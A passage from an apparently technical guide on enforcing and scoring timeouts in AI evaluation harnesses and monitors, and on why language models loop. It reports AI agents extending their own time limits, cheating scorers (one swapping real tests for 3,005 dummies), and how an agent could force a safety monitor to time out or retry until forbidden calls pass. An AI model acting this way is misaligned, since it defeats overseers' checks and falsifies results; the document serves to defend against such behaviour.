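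Other developers have run into the same restriction. The collabllm repository's test file *test_timeout_decorator_cpu.py* includes a test for signal-based timeouts in a thread. The developers disabled it, noting that it will not pass and is there "just to show why use_signals should not be used".

Signals also depend on the code they interrupt. Suppose that a submission runs in the scorer's own process and contains this loop:

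```python
while True:
    try:
        digit_sum(-7)
    except:
        pass
```

The handler raises its error inside the `try` block, the `except` line discards it, and the loop starts again. The alarm goes off only once, so no timeout remains. Programmers write such `except` lines by habit, so a submission may contain one without any intent to defeat the scorer.

### When the caller stops waiting

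The 30-second fallback in verl limits how long the caller waits, but it does not by itself end the process doing the work. When the time runs out, Python can report the timeout to the caller, but it cannot cancel a task that has already started in this kind of pool.

An answer can lead Math-Verify into a long calculation in C, which the alarm can't interrupt. After 30 seconds the caller moves on, but the calculation still occupies one of the four processes. Three more such answers occupy the rest. Unless the harness replaces the stuck processes, every later answer, however simple, will wait in the queue until its own 30 seconds expire, before Math-Verify starts checking it. The log will make these answers look slow, although they timed out because the pool was full.

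An abandoned worker can do other damage. If the harness retries a test in the same directory, the first run may still be writing to the files that the second run reads. If the harness abandons a request to a judge model, the provider may keep generating a reply and charge for it. Abandoned threads are worse than abandoned processes because Python has no supported way to kill a thread from outside.

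When a task times out, the harness must therefore both stop waiting and end the worker, then confirm that the worker has ended. Python 3.14 added a method that kills all the processes in a pool. Calling it also ends tasks that were running normally, so the harness has to rerun them.

### Processes and containers

On Linux, a program can ignore an ordinary request to terminate, but it cannot catch or block the SIGKILL signal, which makes the operating system end the process without running any more of its code. HumanEval's published scorer uses SIGKILL as a backup. It runs each submission in a child process, where a different signal interrupts the code after three seconds. If the child is still running a second later, the parent kills it with SIGKILL.

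Killing a process does not kill the processes it started. If the harness kills a shell that launched `solution.py`, the Python program can keep running and using the processor. It may also hang the harness, because a harness that captures output often reads until every program holding the output channel has closed it, and the surviving program still has it open. An earlier version of Python's `subprocess.run` could hang this way after its timeout expired.

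To prevent this, the harness can start the submission in a new *process group* and kill the whole group. A child process can leave the group by starting its own, as many background services do. Linux *control groups* are stricter because a process cannot leave one without special permission. Recent kernels can also kill everything in a control group at once. Even SIGKILL may not end a process that is waiting inside the kernel, for instance on a failed network disk, until the wait is over.

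Destroying the container kills every process in it, including children that left their process group, so the harness doesn't need to track what the agent started. This works only if the container software responds, which is why Inspect keeps a timer on the host as well as one inside the container. The agent's files are deleted with the container, so the harness must first copy out anything the scorer will read, and that copying needs a timeout too. Anything the agent started elsewhere, such as a job on a cloud service, keeps running. If the kernel is stuck, destroying the container doesn't help, because the container shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the host can still switch it off.

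### Watchdogs and protected timers

None of these methods works if the harness that should apply them is stuck. A *watchdog* is a separate program that kills or restarts the harness if the harness stops sending it regular messages. Because it runs in another process, a watchdog can still act when Inspect's thread is stuck in `digit_sum(-7)`.

The messages have to come from the thread that does the work. Suppose the harness sends one every 10 seconds and the watchdog acts after 60 seconds of silence. If the main thread sends them, they stop as soon as `digit_sum` blocks it, and the watchdog acts within about a minute. A background thread would keep sending them while the main thread is stuck, so the watchdog would never act. The waiting period also needs a margin, since a harness may pause for half a minute to load a large file, and too short a period would make the watchdog kill working evaluations.

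If the watchdog runs on the same machine as the program it monitors, an operating system crash stops both. Many servers therefore have a hardware watchdog, a circuit that counts down and restarts the machine unless software resets the count in time. The circuit runs no evaluation code and contains almost nothing that could hang.

The evaluated code must not be able to change its limit, whatever mechanism enforces it. Code in the scorer's process can cancel the alarm with `signal.alarm(0)` or replace the function that reads the clock. An agent with administrator rights in its container can kill a timer that runs there. This can happen without any plan to cheat. In 2024, Sakana AI reported that when its automated research system's experiments hit a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

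The limit and the timer should therefore be outside the sandbox, under an account that the agent can't use. The timer should also read a clock that only moves forward, because a correction to the system's date could otherwise lengthen or shorten a run. Inspect partly follows this separation, since code in the harness process can suspend the working limit but an agent's code in the sandbox can't. A team that runs someone else's agent software inside the harness process loses that protection, so it should either move the software into a sandbox or have another process enforce the time limit.

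## What to record when a run is cut off

A cut-off guarantees that a run ends, but it doesn't supply an answer. The harness still has to record a result for the task, and a monitor that runs out of time still has to allow or block the agent's action. If the developer doesn't choose a rule for these cases, the code will apply a default, often a score of zero.

### Four ways to count a cut-off

Suppose that a model attempts 100 tasks. It passes 60 and fails 15, and the harness cuts off the other 25.

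| Rule for cut-offs | Reported score | What the rule takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 60% | the limit is part of the task |
| Exclude | 80% (60 of 75) | the missing runs would have passed as often as the rest |
| Retry once | 70%, if 10 of the 25 retries pass | the cause lay outside the model |
| Report as unknown | between 60% and 85% | nothing about the 25 missing results |

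Counting cut-offs as failures gives an exact measure, but only of how many tasks the model completes within the limit, so anyone who reports the 60% should also report the limit. Inspect's approach has nearly the same effect in practice. It scores whatever output exists when a sample reaches its limit, and UK AISI notes that the result is nearly always "incorrect".

Excluding cut-off runs can inflate a model's score because hard tasks tend to take longer, so the excluded runs are often ones the model would have failed. In the extreme case, a model that ran forever on every task it could not solve would score 100%. Excluding a run is reasonable when the cause of the cut-off has nothing to do with the model or the task, such as a power failure, but even then the report should give the number of excluded runs.

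Retrying runs that time out gives a slow model extra chances to pass. If each attempt has a 50% chance of passing and otherwise times out, one retry raises the overall chance to 75%. A model that quickly finishes with a wrong answer gets no second attempt. A harness should therefore retry only after faults in the sandbox or the model's provider, and apply the same policy to every model.

Reporting cut-offs as unknown gives a range, with all 25 counted as failures at the lower end and as passes at the upper end. The range is not a confidence interval, because it doesn't show which values are more likely. If the 100 tasks are a random sample from a larger set, each end also has a sampling error of about four or five percentage points.

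### When a longer limit changes the order

The table compares this model, A, with a faster model, B. The last column gives each model's passes when the developer reruns the evaluation with a longer limit.

| Model | Passes | Failures | Cut-offs | Range | Passes with longer limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 15 | 25 | 60–85% | 80 |
| B | 65 | 20 | 15 | 65–80% | 70 |

B leads by five points under the short limit and trails by ten under the long one. Both results are correct, since B completes more tasks quickly and A completes more eventually. The ranges from the short runs overlapped, so those runs could not show which model would lead with more time. Excluding the cut-off runs would have predicted 80% for A, which is right, and 76% for B, which is too high.

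In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how time limits affect scores on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. At the default limits, more than half of the failed runs had timed out. The share ranged from 18% with Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code, depending on the agent software around the model. With GPT-5.4, the Codex software scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2, a simpler program, but the gap closed when the researchers allowed up to 32 times the default time. With GPT-5.4 mini, a gap of 30 points shrank to 5. This is a milder change than the swap between A and B, but a reader of the default scores would have mistaken a difference in speed for a difference in ability.

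Hardware can also affect how often runs are cut off. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), the time limit stopped 12.6% of a larger model's runs and 0.3% of a smaller one's. The two models ran on different machines, so model size alone may not explain the difference.

Testing a shorter limit needs no new runs, unlike testing a longer one. *CheckerBench* (2026) takes existing runs and scores them as if the limit had been 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 minutes. Unfinished runs count as unsuccessful, and all 300 tasks stay in the denominator. *AlphaDiana* (2026) applies 17 lower limits to its recorded attempts in the same way. This works only if the agent would have behaved the same under the shorter limit. An agent told it has ten minutes may skip its own tests or submit a rough answer early.

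A leaderboard has to set the same time limits for everyone. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted results for its agent OB-1 that seemed to earn first place on Terminal-Bench. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the company had set every task's limit to 30 minutes, although most tasks allowed five. This lengthened the limit on 75 tasks, shortened it on three and left two unchanged. The maintainers withdrew the score. OpenBlock Labs then reran the agent with the correct limits, and it came first again.

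When developers compare running times instead of marks, leaving out the cut-off runs would favour whichever program fails to finish the hardest inputs. A common remedy, *PAR-k*, counts each cut-off run as *k* times the limit and averages over all inputs. The choice of *k* can decide which program wins. Suppose there are 100 inputs and a limit of 300 seconds. Scorer X finishes 90 inputs in 10 seconds each, and scorer Y finishes 95 in 50 seconds each. With *k* = 1, X averages 39 seconds and Y averages 62.5. With *k* = 10, X averages 309 seconds and Y averages 197.5. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) therefore reports its results for *k* = 1, 2 and 10. Its three methods rank in the same order each time, because the method that finished most often also had the lowest average at *k* = 1.

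### Work left behind at the limit

An agent may have done much or all of a task when its time runs out, and a benchmark can either score that work or ignore it. *TML-Bench* (2026) ignores it and marks an overlong run as a timeout even if a submission file exists. *CLOSER-Bench* (2026) scores the agent's patch if the scorer can process it, and reports the timeout next to the score.

Terminal-Bench also grades the state the agent leaves, and Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of the timed-out runs passed. These agents had solved the task but kept working. This complicates the range in the earlier example, which depends on no cut-off run having passed and on more time never turning a pass into a failure, though an agent that keeps editing a correct solution might break it.

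*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate how much the scoring rule for cut-off runs matters. It stops each run after five hours and scores whatever files are in the output directory. Only 3.8% of runs reached the limit, with a mean score of 20.7 out of 100, against 33.2 for the others. Scoring those files gives an overall mean of about 32.7. Giving the cut-off runs zero would lower it to 31.9, and excluding them would raise it to 33.2. The difference is little more than one point because cut-offs are rare. Excluding them would also remove hard tasks more often than easy ones, since 6.4% of runs in the hardest group of tasks reached the limit, compared with 3.1% in the easiest.

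### Memory limits and the eight-hour timeout

A container that exceeds its memory limit usually ends before the agent has finished, so memory limits raise the same question as time limits. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment that ran the same model, agent software and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six settings for memory and processor use. Under the strictest setting, the system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the resources recommended for its task, while the loosest setting had no cap. The pass rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting. The experiment did not vary the time limit, so this difference measures the effect of machine resources, not timeouts.

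The intermediate settings help explain the gap. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of runs under the strict setting to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, but any change in the pass rate was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the runs that crashed under the strict setting would have failed anyway, so counting them as failures had little effect on the score. With still more resources, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the pass rate rose by almost 4 points, because the extra memory let agents succeed with methods that had not been possible before. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of standard packages, and a tight memory limit ends the run during installation. Other models use a leaner solution.

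Anthropic repeated the test on 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, and found that scores were only 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. It advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups match.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method to set time limits as well as memory and processor limits. The maintainers ran the tasks with far more resources than they expected to need, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour agent timeout, which frontier models rarely or never reach, though Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the model's output limit, so even with a long time limit, an evaluation still needs a rule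 for runs without an answer.

A longer timeout narrows the range of possible scores. If only one run in 100 reaches the limit, the range is one percentage point wide, and it hardly matters whether that run is recorded as a failure or as unknown. But a longer timeout also makes new scores incomparable with old ones. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now distinguish changes to the scorer, which only require rescoring existing runs, from changes that require new runs, such as a different time limit, since rescoring can't account for work an agent never had time to do.

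### Did the agent stop, or did the clock stop it?

More time helps only agents that would have used it. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, studied coding tasks with limits of two to ten hours and sorted 526 failures by cause:

| Main cause of failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The submitted code was wrong or incomplete | 219 | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 165 | 31.4% |
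| The agent tried to cheat the scorer | 81 | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 40 | 7.6% |
| The agent's own tests were inadequate | 21 | 4.0% |

In one run, an agent building a C compiler saw 778 of 780 visible tests pass and submitted its work as final. The task required every test to pass, so the agent scored zero. The harness had not stopped it, and a longer limit would not have changed its decision. In another run, an agent was still working on a tool for Java programmers when its three hours ended, with 42.8% of the main tests passing.

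The 165 runs labeled as timeouts include agents stuck in loops and programs that hung, so not all of them would have succeeded with more time. They exclude some runs that reached the limit, because each run gets only one category and timeout has the lowest priority. For example, a run that shows evidence of cheating counts as cheating even if it also ran out of time. A language model assigned the initial labels, and the researchers did not measure whether another model would agree. They removed 141 runs in which the infrastructure crashed before the agent did anything, and 79 with too little evidence to classify.

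*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) avoids part of this problem by allowing several labels for one run, such as a timeout and a wrong algorithm. Its instructions for recognising a timeout include indirect signs, such as a running time within about 5% of the limit or a last message that announces a step the agent never took. To spare later readers this guesswork, a harness should record how the run ended (the agent finished, the agent gave up, a particular limit was reached, or the infrastructure failed) separately from the scorer's mark, along with the limit and the time used. Anyone can then apply a different rule without repeating the evaluation.

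Buchanan and colleagues excluded infrastructure failures, roughly 27% of all runs, from their analysis of how runs ended. If the agents' heavy use of memory or the network caused some of these failures, the analysis understates how often agents fail.

### An early exit can look like a pass

In the cases so far, the harness detects that a run ended early. A more serious error occurs when the harness misses this and records a pass. When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit status, and zero conventionally means that it reported no error. A process that ended before running any tests can also return zero. Submitted code that runs in the same process as its tests can end that process, whether by design or through a stray call to `exit`.

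Counting failures has the same weakness. Suppose a scorer tests `digit_sum` on 482, 0 and −7, and saves each result to a file. The first two tests pass, the third loops forever, and the harness kills the process. The file contains two passes and no failures. If the scorer then computes `all(results)` in Python, it gets `True`. It would get `True` for an empty file as well, because `all` returns `False` only when the list contains a false item.

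A safer scorer starts from the list of tests that should have run, and requires a recorded pass for each of them:

```python
def mark(expected, results):
    if not expected:
        raise ValueError("no tests listed")
    if any(results.get(t) == "fail" for t in expected):
        return "fail"
    if all(results.get(t) == "pass" for t in expected):
        return "pass"
    return "unknown"
```

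For `digit_sum`, the result for −7 is missing, so the function returns "unknown". The harness can then check how the process ended and count a timeout as a failure if that is its rule. The function returns "fail" if any recorded result is a failure, even if other results are missing, because no later test could make the submission correct.

The check on `expected` guards against a fault in the scorer's own files. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a broken build left one task's scorer without its reference data, and the scorer accepted wrong outputs. Buchanan and colleagues found that the pass rate on that task fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair.

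The scorer for one SWE-Marathon task, a rewrite of the Kubernetes software in Rust, requires an exit status of zero, no failed tests and at least 3,000 passed tests. The minimum rules out an empty or truncated test run but does not show that the right tests ran. Desai and colleagues describe an agent that emptied the real tests and added 3,005 dummy ones. Separate checks on the test files and build tools caught the change, and the run scored zero. A scorer should therefore check results against a list of expected test names, and keep that list and the test files where the submission cannot change them. If the submission can write to the results file, it can also forge the names, so a process outside its control has to write the record.

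SWE-Marathon also tests each scorer before release by running an agent that does nothing. If that agent passes, the scorer counts missing evidence as success.

### When a monitor runs out of time

A harness can record a result as "unknown" and let a reader interpret it later, but a monitor that has to approve an agent's action can't leave the question open, because the action either happens or doesn't. When the monitor reaches its limit without a verdict, the developer can have the system allow the action (*failing open*), refuse it (*failing closed*), hold it for a person to review, or pass it to a simpler check that is certain to finish quickly.

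Suppose that an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor judges correctly whenever it finishes, but times out on 2% of calls at random. That leaves 200 calls without a verdict, 2 of them harmful. Suppose also that the simpler check catches half of the harmful calls and wrongly refuses 5% of the harmless ones. The last column shows what happens if the agent can make the monitor time out on all 100 harmful calls:

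| On a timeout | Random timeouts | Every harmful call times out |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 2 harmful calls go through | 100 harmful calls go through |
| Refuse | 198 harmless calls blocked | 198 harmless calls blocked |
| Hold for a person | 200 calls delayed | 298 calls delayed |
| Simpler check | 1 harmful call goes through, about 10 harmless calls blocked | 50 harmful calls go through, about 10 harmless calls blocked |

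With random timeouts, refusing timed-out calls blocks 99 harmless calls for every harmful one. This is worthwhile only if one harmful call does more damage than blocking 99 harmless ones, which may be true of payments but not of web searches. In the last column, refusing timed-out calls blocks about two harmless calls for every harmful one, so it is worthwhile even if a harmful call does far less damage.

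An agent may be able to increase the monitor's running time, even unintentionally, by sending it long or complicated input. A monitor that reads whole documents may time out most often on large data transfers, which may also be the riskiest calls. Even if timeouts are random, retries can get a forbidden call through. If 2% of checks time out, the system allows actions after a timeout, and the agent repeats a forbidden call 50 times, the chance that at least one attempt times out and goes through is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Refusing the action on a timeout prevents this, because a retry can then succeed only if the monitor approves it.

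Refusing has risks too. If the monitor's server fails, all the agent's work stops. An outsider could cause the same stoppage deliberately by placing a very long document where the agent will read it. Refusal can also do direct harm if it interrupts a sequence of actions, for instance when the agent has taken a database offline but not yet restored it. Developers may therefore need a different rule for each kind of action.

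Holding an action for review works if the volume is low. At five minutes each, 200 held actions take a reviewer almost 17 hours. The hold also needs a time limit, since the reviewer may never answer, and when it expires the system must still allow or refuse the action.

A simpler check could be a Cedar policy or a finite-state monitor with a cap on the size of its input. Its error rates matter more if the agent can cause a timeout and then send a call that the simpler check is known to miss. The 50 in the table could then rise towards 100. The simpler check also needs a rule for its own errors, as Cedar's treatment of a failing `forbid` policy showed. Refusal is the safer last resort for irreversible actions. A cap on the size of each call's arguments, which Cedar also needs, makes refusal necessary less often.

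## Text generators and agents as parts of an evaluation

A developer can work out how many operations a language model needs to produce one token, but usually can't know in advance how many tokens it will produce. Anyone who builds a judge model or tests an agent can therefore guarantee a limit on the computation in each step, but not on the number of steps.

### One pass through a network

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a table of weights, applies a simple function to the results and passes them on. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs does a million multiplications whatever the input is, so 50 such layers do 50 million. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network of fixed depth always halts, because it has a finite number of layers and each one halts. The same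 holds for a recurrent network, which applies one layer repeatedly, if the number of repetitions is fixed in advance.

Most current language models are transformers, in which each token draws on all the earlier ones. The work per token therefore grows with the length of the text, but the model's maximum text length limits it. This limits the number of operations but not the elapsed time, since a busy server may take a long time to start. If a scorer needs only one pass, such as a reward model that reads an answer and outputs a single number, its whole computation takes a bounded number of operations.

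Some networks have no fixed depth. A deep equilibrium model applies the same layer repeatedly until the output stops changing, and whether it stops depends on the weights. For example, a layer that replaces *x* with *x*/2 + 1, starting from 0, gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. Each change is half the previous one, so the change falls below 0.001 on the 11th pass. From the same starting point, a layer that replaces *x* with 1 − *x* alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A proof that every pass shrinks the change by at least a fixed factor would bound the number of passes, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this property.

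Other networks set their own depth. In adaptive computation time, which Alex Graves introduced in 2016, the network produces a halting score at each step and stops when the scores add up to nearly 1. If the scores start at 0.3 and each is half the last, their sum never exceeds 0.6 and the network never stops. Developers usually cap the number of passes in both designs. Melo and colleagues would prefer to build the limit into the network, with update rules that provably settle within a manageable number of steps. A proof that the output settles eventually would not be enough, because it gives no bound on the number of steps.

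### Drawing tokens until the end token

To generate text, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A *decoding rule* picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Generation stops when the rule picks a special end token.

Under *pure sampling*, the rule draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) calls a model *tight* if the probabilities of all finite texts add up to 1. If they add up to less, the remaining probability has "leaked" to texts that never end. The paper proves that many popular families of language model are tight.

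*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple sufficient condition for generated text to end with probability 1. If the numbers in the network's last layer stay within fixed limits, as common normalization methods ensure, the end token's probability never falls below some positive constant *c*. The chance that the text has not ended after *t* tokens is then at most (1 − *c*)^*t*, which tends to zero.

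Ending with probability one is weaker than halting. A program that tosses a coin until it lands heads ends with probability one, but it is not total, because an endless run of tails is possible. The constant may also be too small to help. With *c* = 0.001, the average length is at most 1,000 tokens, but with *c* = 10^−12 it can be as high as a trillion.

### Decoding rules that never pick the end token

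Developers rarely use pure sampling, because it sometimes draws very unlikely tokens that spoil the text. Most rules drop the unlikely tokens first, and they may drop the end token too. Suppose that after any text, a model gives "good" a probability of 50%, "clear" 40% and the end token 10%:

| Decoding rule | What it can pick | Does the text end? |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | all three | with probability one, after 10 tokens on average |
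| Greedy: always the most probable token | "good" | never |
| Top-*k* with *k* = 2: sample from the two most probable | "good", "clear" | never |
| Top-*p* at 0.8: sample from the smallest set with a total probability above 0.8 | "good", "clear" | never |
| Top-*p* at 0.95 | all three | with probability one, after 10 tokens on average |

Welleck and colleagues prove that this can also happen with neural language models. They construct a network whose text ends with probability one under pure sampling, but which always ranks the end token last. Any decoding rule that drops at least the lowest-ranked token then produces endless text. Beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial texts at each step, has the same problem.

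They also tested trained models. They gave the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the first ten tokens of Wikipedia passages and let it continue by greedy decoding. After 500 tokens, 37.91% of the texts had not ended. Two smaller recurrent networks had a limit of 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest text in their training data. Greedy decoding left about 12% of texts unfinished with one network and 1.5% with the other, while all texts ended with pure sampling. The unfinished texts had gone on far longer than the training data would suggest, though no experiment can show that a text would never end.

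One remedy is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step. This restores ending with probability one, though the text may still repeat itself for a long time first. The other remedy changes the model so that the end token's probability rises at every step. After *t* tokens it is at least 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*t*, where the developer chooses *ε*. Once it passes one half, greedy decoding has to pick the end token, which gives a true time bound:

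| *ε* | Greedy decoding must end by about |
|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 277 tokens |
| 0.001 | 693 tokens |
| 0.0001 | 6,931 tokens |

These bounds agree with the experiments. With *ε* = 0.0025, every GPT-2 text ended within 500 tokens, while with 0.001 some did not. But the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, rose from 20.92 to 27.25. A judge with such a tight bound also couldn't write a long explanation when it needed one.

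### The chance of staying in a loop

Endless text is usually repetitive. Suppose that a model has started to repeat a sentence, and let *p*ₖ be the chance that it leaves the loop during repetition *k*, given that it hasn't left before. The chance that it completes *n* repetitions is the product

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) ... (1 − *p*ₙ).

Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that researchers can calculate this product without waiting for a loop to happen. The text so far is known exactly as long as the model stays in the loop, so one pass over the repeated text gives the probability of every token that would continue the loop.

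The product can behave in quite different ways:

| Chance of leaving at repetition *k* | Chance of completing *n* repetitions | *n* = 10 | *n* = 1,000 | Mean number completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 every time | 0.9^*n* | 35% | practically zero | 9 |
| 1/(*k* + 1) | 1/(*n* + 1) | 9.1% | 0.1% | infinite |
| 1/(*k* + 1)² | (*n* + 2)/(2(*n* + 1)) | 54.5% | 50.05% | infinite |

In the second row, each factor is *k*/(*k* + 1), so the product of the first *n* factors is 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × *n*/(*n* + 1), which simplifies to 1/(*n* + 1). This tends to zero, so the loop ends with probability one. The mean number of repetitions is the sum of the chances of completing at least one, at least two and so on. Here that is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which grows without limit.

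In the third row, each factor is *k*(*k* + 2)/(*k* + 1)². After cancellation, the product tends to 1/2, so half of all such loops never end, even though the model has some chance of leaving the loop at every repetition.

In general, if no *p*ₖ equals 1, the chance of looping forever is positive exactly when the sum of the *p*ₖ is finite. This follows from taking logarithms. For *p*ₖ up to one half, −ln(1 − *p*ₖ) lies between *p*ₖ and 2*p*ₖ, so the logarithm of the product stays finite when the sum does and falls without limit when it doesn't. The same calculation explains how a model can fail to be tight. For example, if the end token's chance at position *k* is 1/(*k* + 1)², half the texts never end.

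An infinite mean matters less once the harness caps the number of repetitions. If it stops the loop in the second row after 1,000 repetitions, the mean is about 6.5, and with a cap of a million it is only 13.4. Without a cap, a few enormous runs would dominate the average cost of an evaluation, and averages from past runs would not predict future costs.

For networks that meet Welleck and colleagues' condition, pure sampling rules out both lower rows, because the end token alone gives a fixed minimum chance of leaving the loop. The chance of leaving can still be very small. Chen and Wang measured eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on text repeated up to 200 times. By the end, the median chance of leaving during one repetition ranged from about 10% for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.016% for Qwen3-8B. If Qwen3-8B's chance stayed at that level, a loop would last about 6,300 more repetitions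 on average, or about 126,000 tokens for a 20-token sentence.

### When the exit disappears

A sampling rule that drops unlikely tokens can reduce a model's chance of leaving a loop to exactly zero. Suppose the model gives the next token of its loop a probability of 92%. Top-*p* at 0.9 then keeps only that token, because its probability alone exceeds the threshold. Chen and Wang call a loop *locked* when this happens at every position in the repeated text. Under top-*p* at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of their test passages, depending on the model, were locked throughout the last ten repetitions, compared with none under pure sampling.

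Lowering the temperature makes likely tokens even more likely, which makes locking easier. If the software applies a temperature of 0.7 before top-*p*, a token needs a probability of only about 82% to lock.

If the sampler drops no tokens, the model always has some chance of leaving a loop, but it can still loop until it reaches its token limit. On prompts that asked for structured output such as tables and lists, Qwen3-4B looped until its 3,000-token limit in 59 of 360 responses with its recommended settings. At the same temperature with no tokens dropped, 53 responses still looped to the limit, because a tiny chance of leaving a loop makes almost no difference over 3,000 tokens.

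### How often reasoning models loop

Reasoning models work through a problem in a long text before they answer, which gives them more opportunity to loop. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open models on problems from AIME, a school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30 tokens at least 20 times. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, chosen because they tend to cause loops. The two columns use different definitions and decoding rules, so only comparisons within a column are fair:

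| Model | Looping on AIME, greedy decoding | Looping on LoopBench, sampling |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | – | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 50% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | – |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | – | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | – | 5% |

The closed models date from 2025, so their rates may not apply to current models. In Duan and colleagues' tests, neither closed model in the table looped on AIME problems. A low rate on ordinary benchmarks therefore doesn't show that a judge will rarely loop on unusual material.

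OpenThinker3-1.5B, the student, learned from text generated by QwQ-32B, its teacher, yet it loops far more often than the teacher does. Pipis and colleagues attribute this to errors in learning. Suppose that at one point in a proof, the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the student can't distinguish the correct step from four others, it learns to divide the 70% equally among the five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is now the student's most probable choice, so greedy decoding picks it every time the same situation recurs.

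OpenThinker3-1.5B looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of its responses to the hardest third and 13% of those to the easiest third. A higher temperature removes most loops, but the student's responses remain longer than the teacher's because the student still gives the useful steps too little probability.

Pipis and colleagues find that larger models in a family loop less, but Duan and colleagues find no significant correlation between size and looping. In Duan and colleagues' tests, the looping rate falls from 62% to 50% between the 7B and 32B DeepSeek models in the table, but the three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all loop on 27% to 31% of tasks.

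### Remedies without a guarantee

Some researchers change the network itself. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 4 models, which often loop when asked for long factual lists, in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* Asked for the 88 constellations, one model gave 47 mostly correct entries and then wrote "Volans" for the rest. Editing a few internal components reduced loops on new prompts and random seeds from 46 to 12 of 384 responses. When the two larger models were allowed more tokens, they got stuck in another way, repeatedly correcting and rephrasing the same uncertain fact without settling it.

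*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that monitors how a model distributes its attention over the prompt and its own text, and adjusts that distribution when it resembles the pattern of a loop. The method lowered loop rates by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models. It requires access to the model's internals, which a developer who uses a judge through an API doesn't have.

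The most common remedy is a penalty that lowers the score of tokens the model has already used. Chen and Wang distinguish penalties with a fixed maximum from those that keep growing. Suppose top-*p* is set at 0.9, so that a word with odds of at least 9 to 1 is always chosen, and the loop's next word has a probability of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. Subtracting a penalty of 2 from the word's logit divides its odds by about 7.4, to 13 to 1, so the word is still always chosen. A penalty that grows with each repetition will eventually bring the odds below 9 to 1, unless the word's score before the penalty rises just as fast.

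DRY, a penalty that several popular programs for running open models apply to repeated text, grows exponentially with the length of the repetition. To protect formatting, it restarts its count after each newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. Structured output such as JSON is full of these characters, so the penalty never gets large when a model repeats a record. In Chen and Wang's tests on six models, all 199 loops that DRY failed to stop had at most seven tokens between such characters.

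DRY can also damage the answers. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, report that it cut one measure of repetition by 47%, and that a model with 70 billion parameters kept its accuracy on mathematics and knowledge tests. Chen and Wang found large losses on smaller models. They also tried a penalty that counts how often the same continuation has occurred, ignoring the formatting characters:

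| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy with no penalty | Change with DRY | Change with the counting penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 94.4% | −2.5 points | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 83.0% | −14.2 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 83.4% | −5.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 50.2% | −11.4 | −1.0 |

Mathematical working often repeats expressions, and DRY penalizes this repetition from the third token. On one problem, Qwen3-4B with DRY derived (*a* + 5)(*b* + 2) but gave (*a* + 5)(*a* + 2) as its answer. Of the 85 MATH-500 problems that the model lost overall, 58 reached the token limit, so DRY made more responses run out of tokens even though it is meant to prevent endless text.

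The changes with the counting penalty are all small enough to be due to chance. With this penalty alone, only one of 1,800 structured responses looped until it reached the limit. But the penalty still interferes with copying. When asked to repeat a text word for word, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 126 of 160 attempts without a penalty, 76 with the counting penalty and 29 with DRY. A developer whose judge has to quote the submission should first test any penalty on that task.

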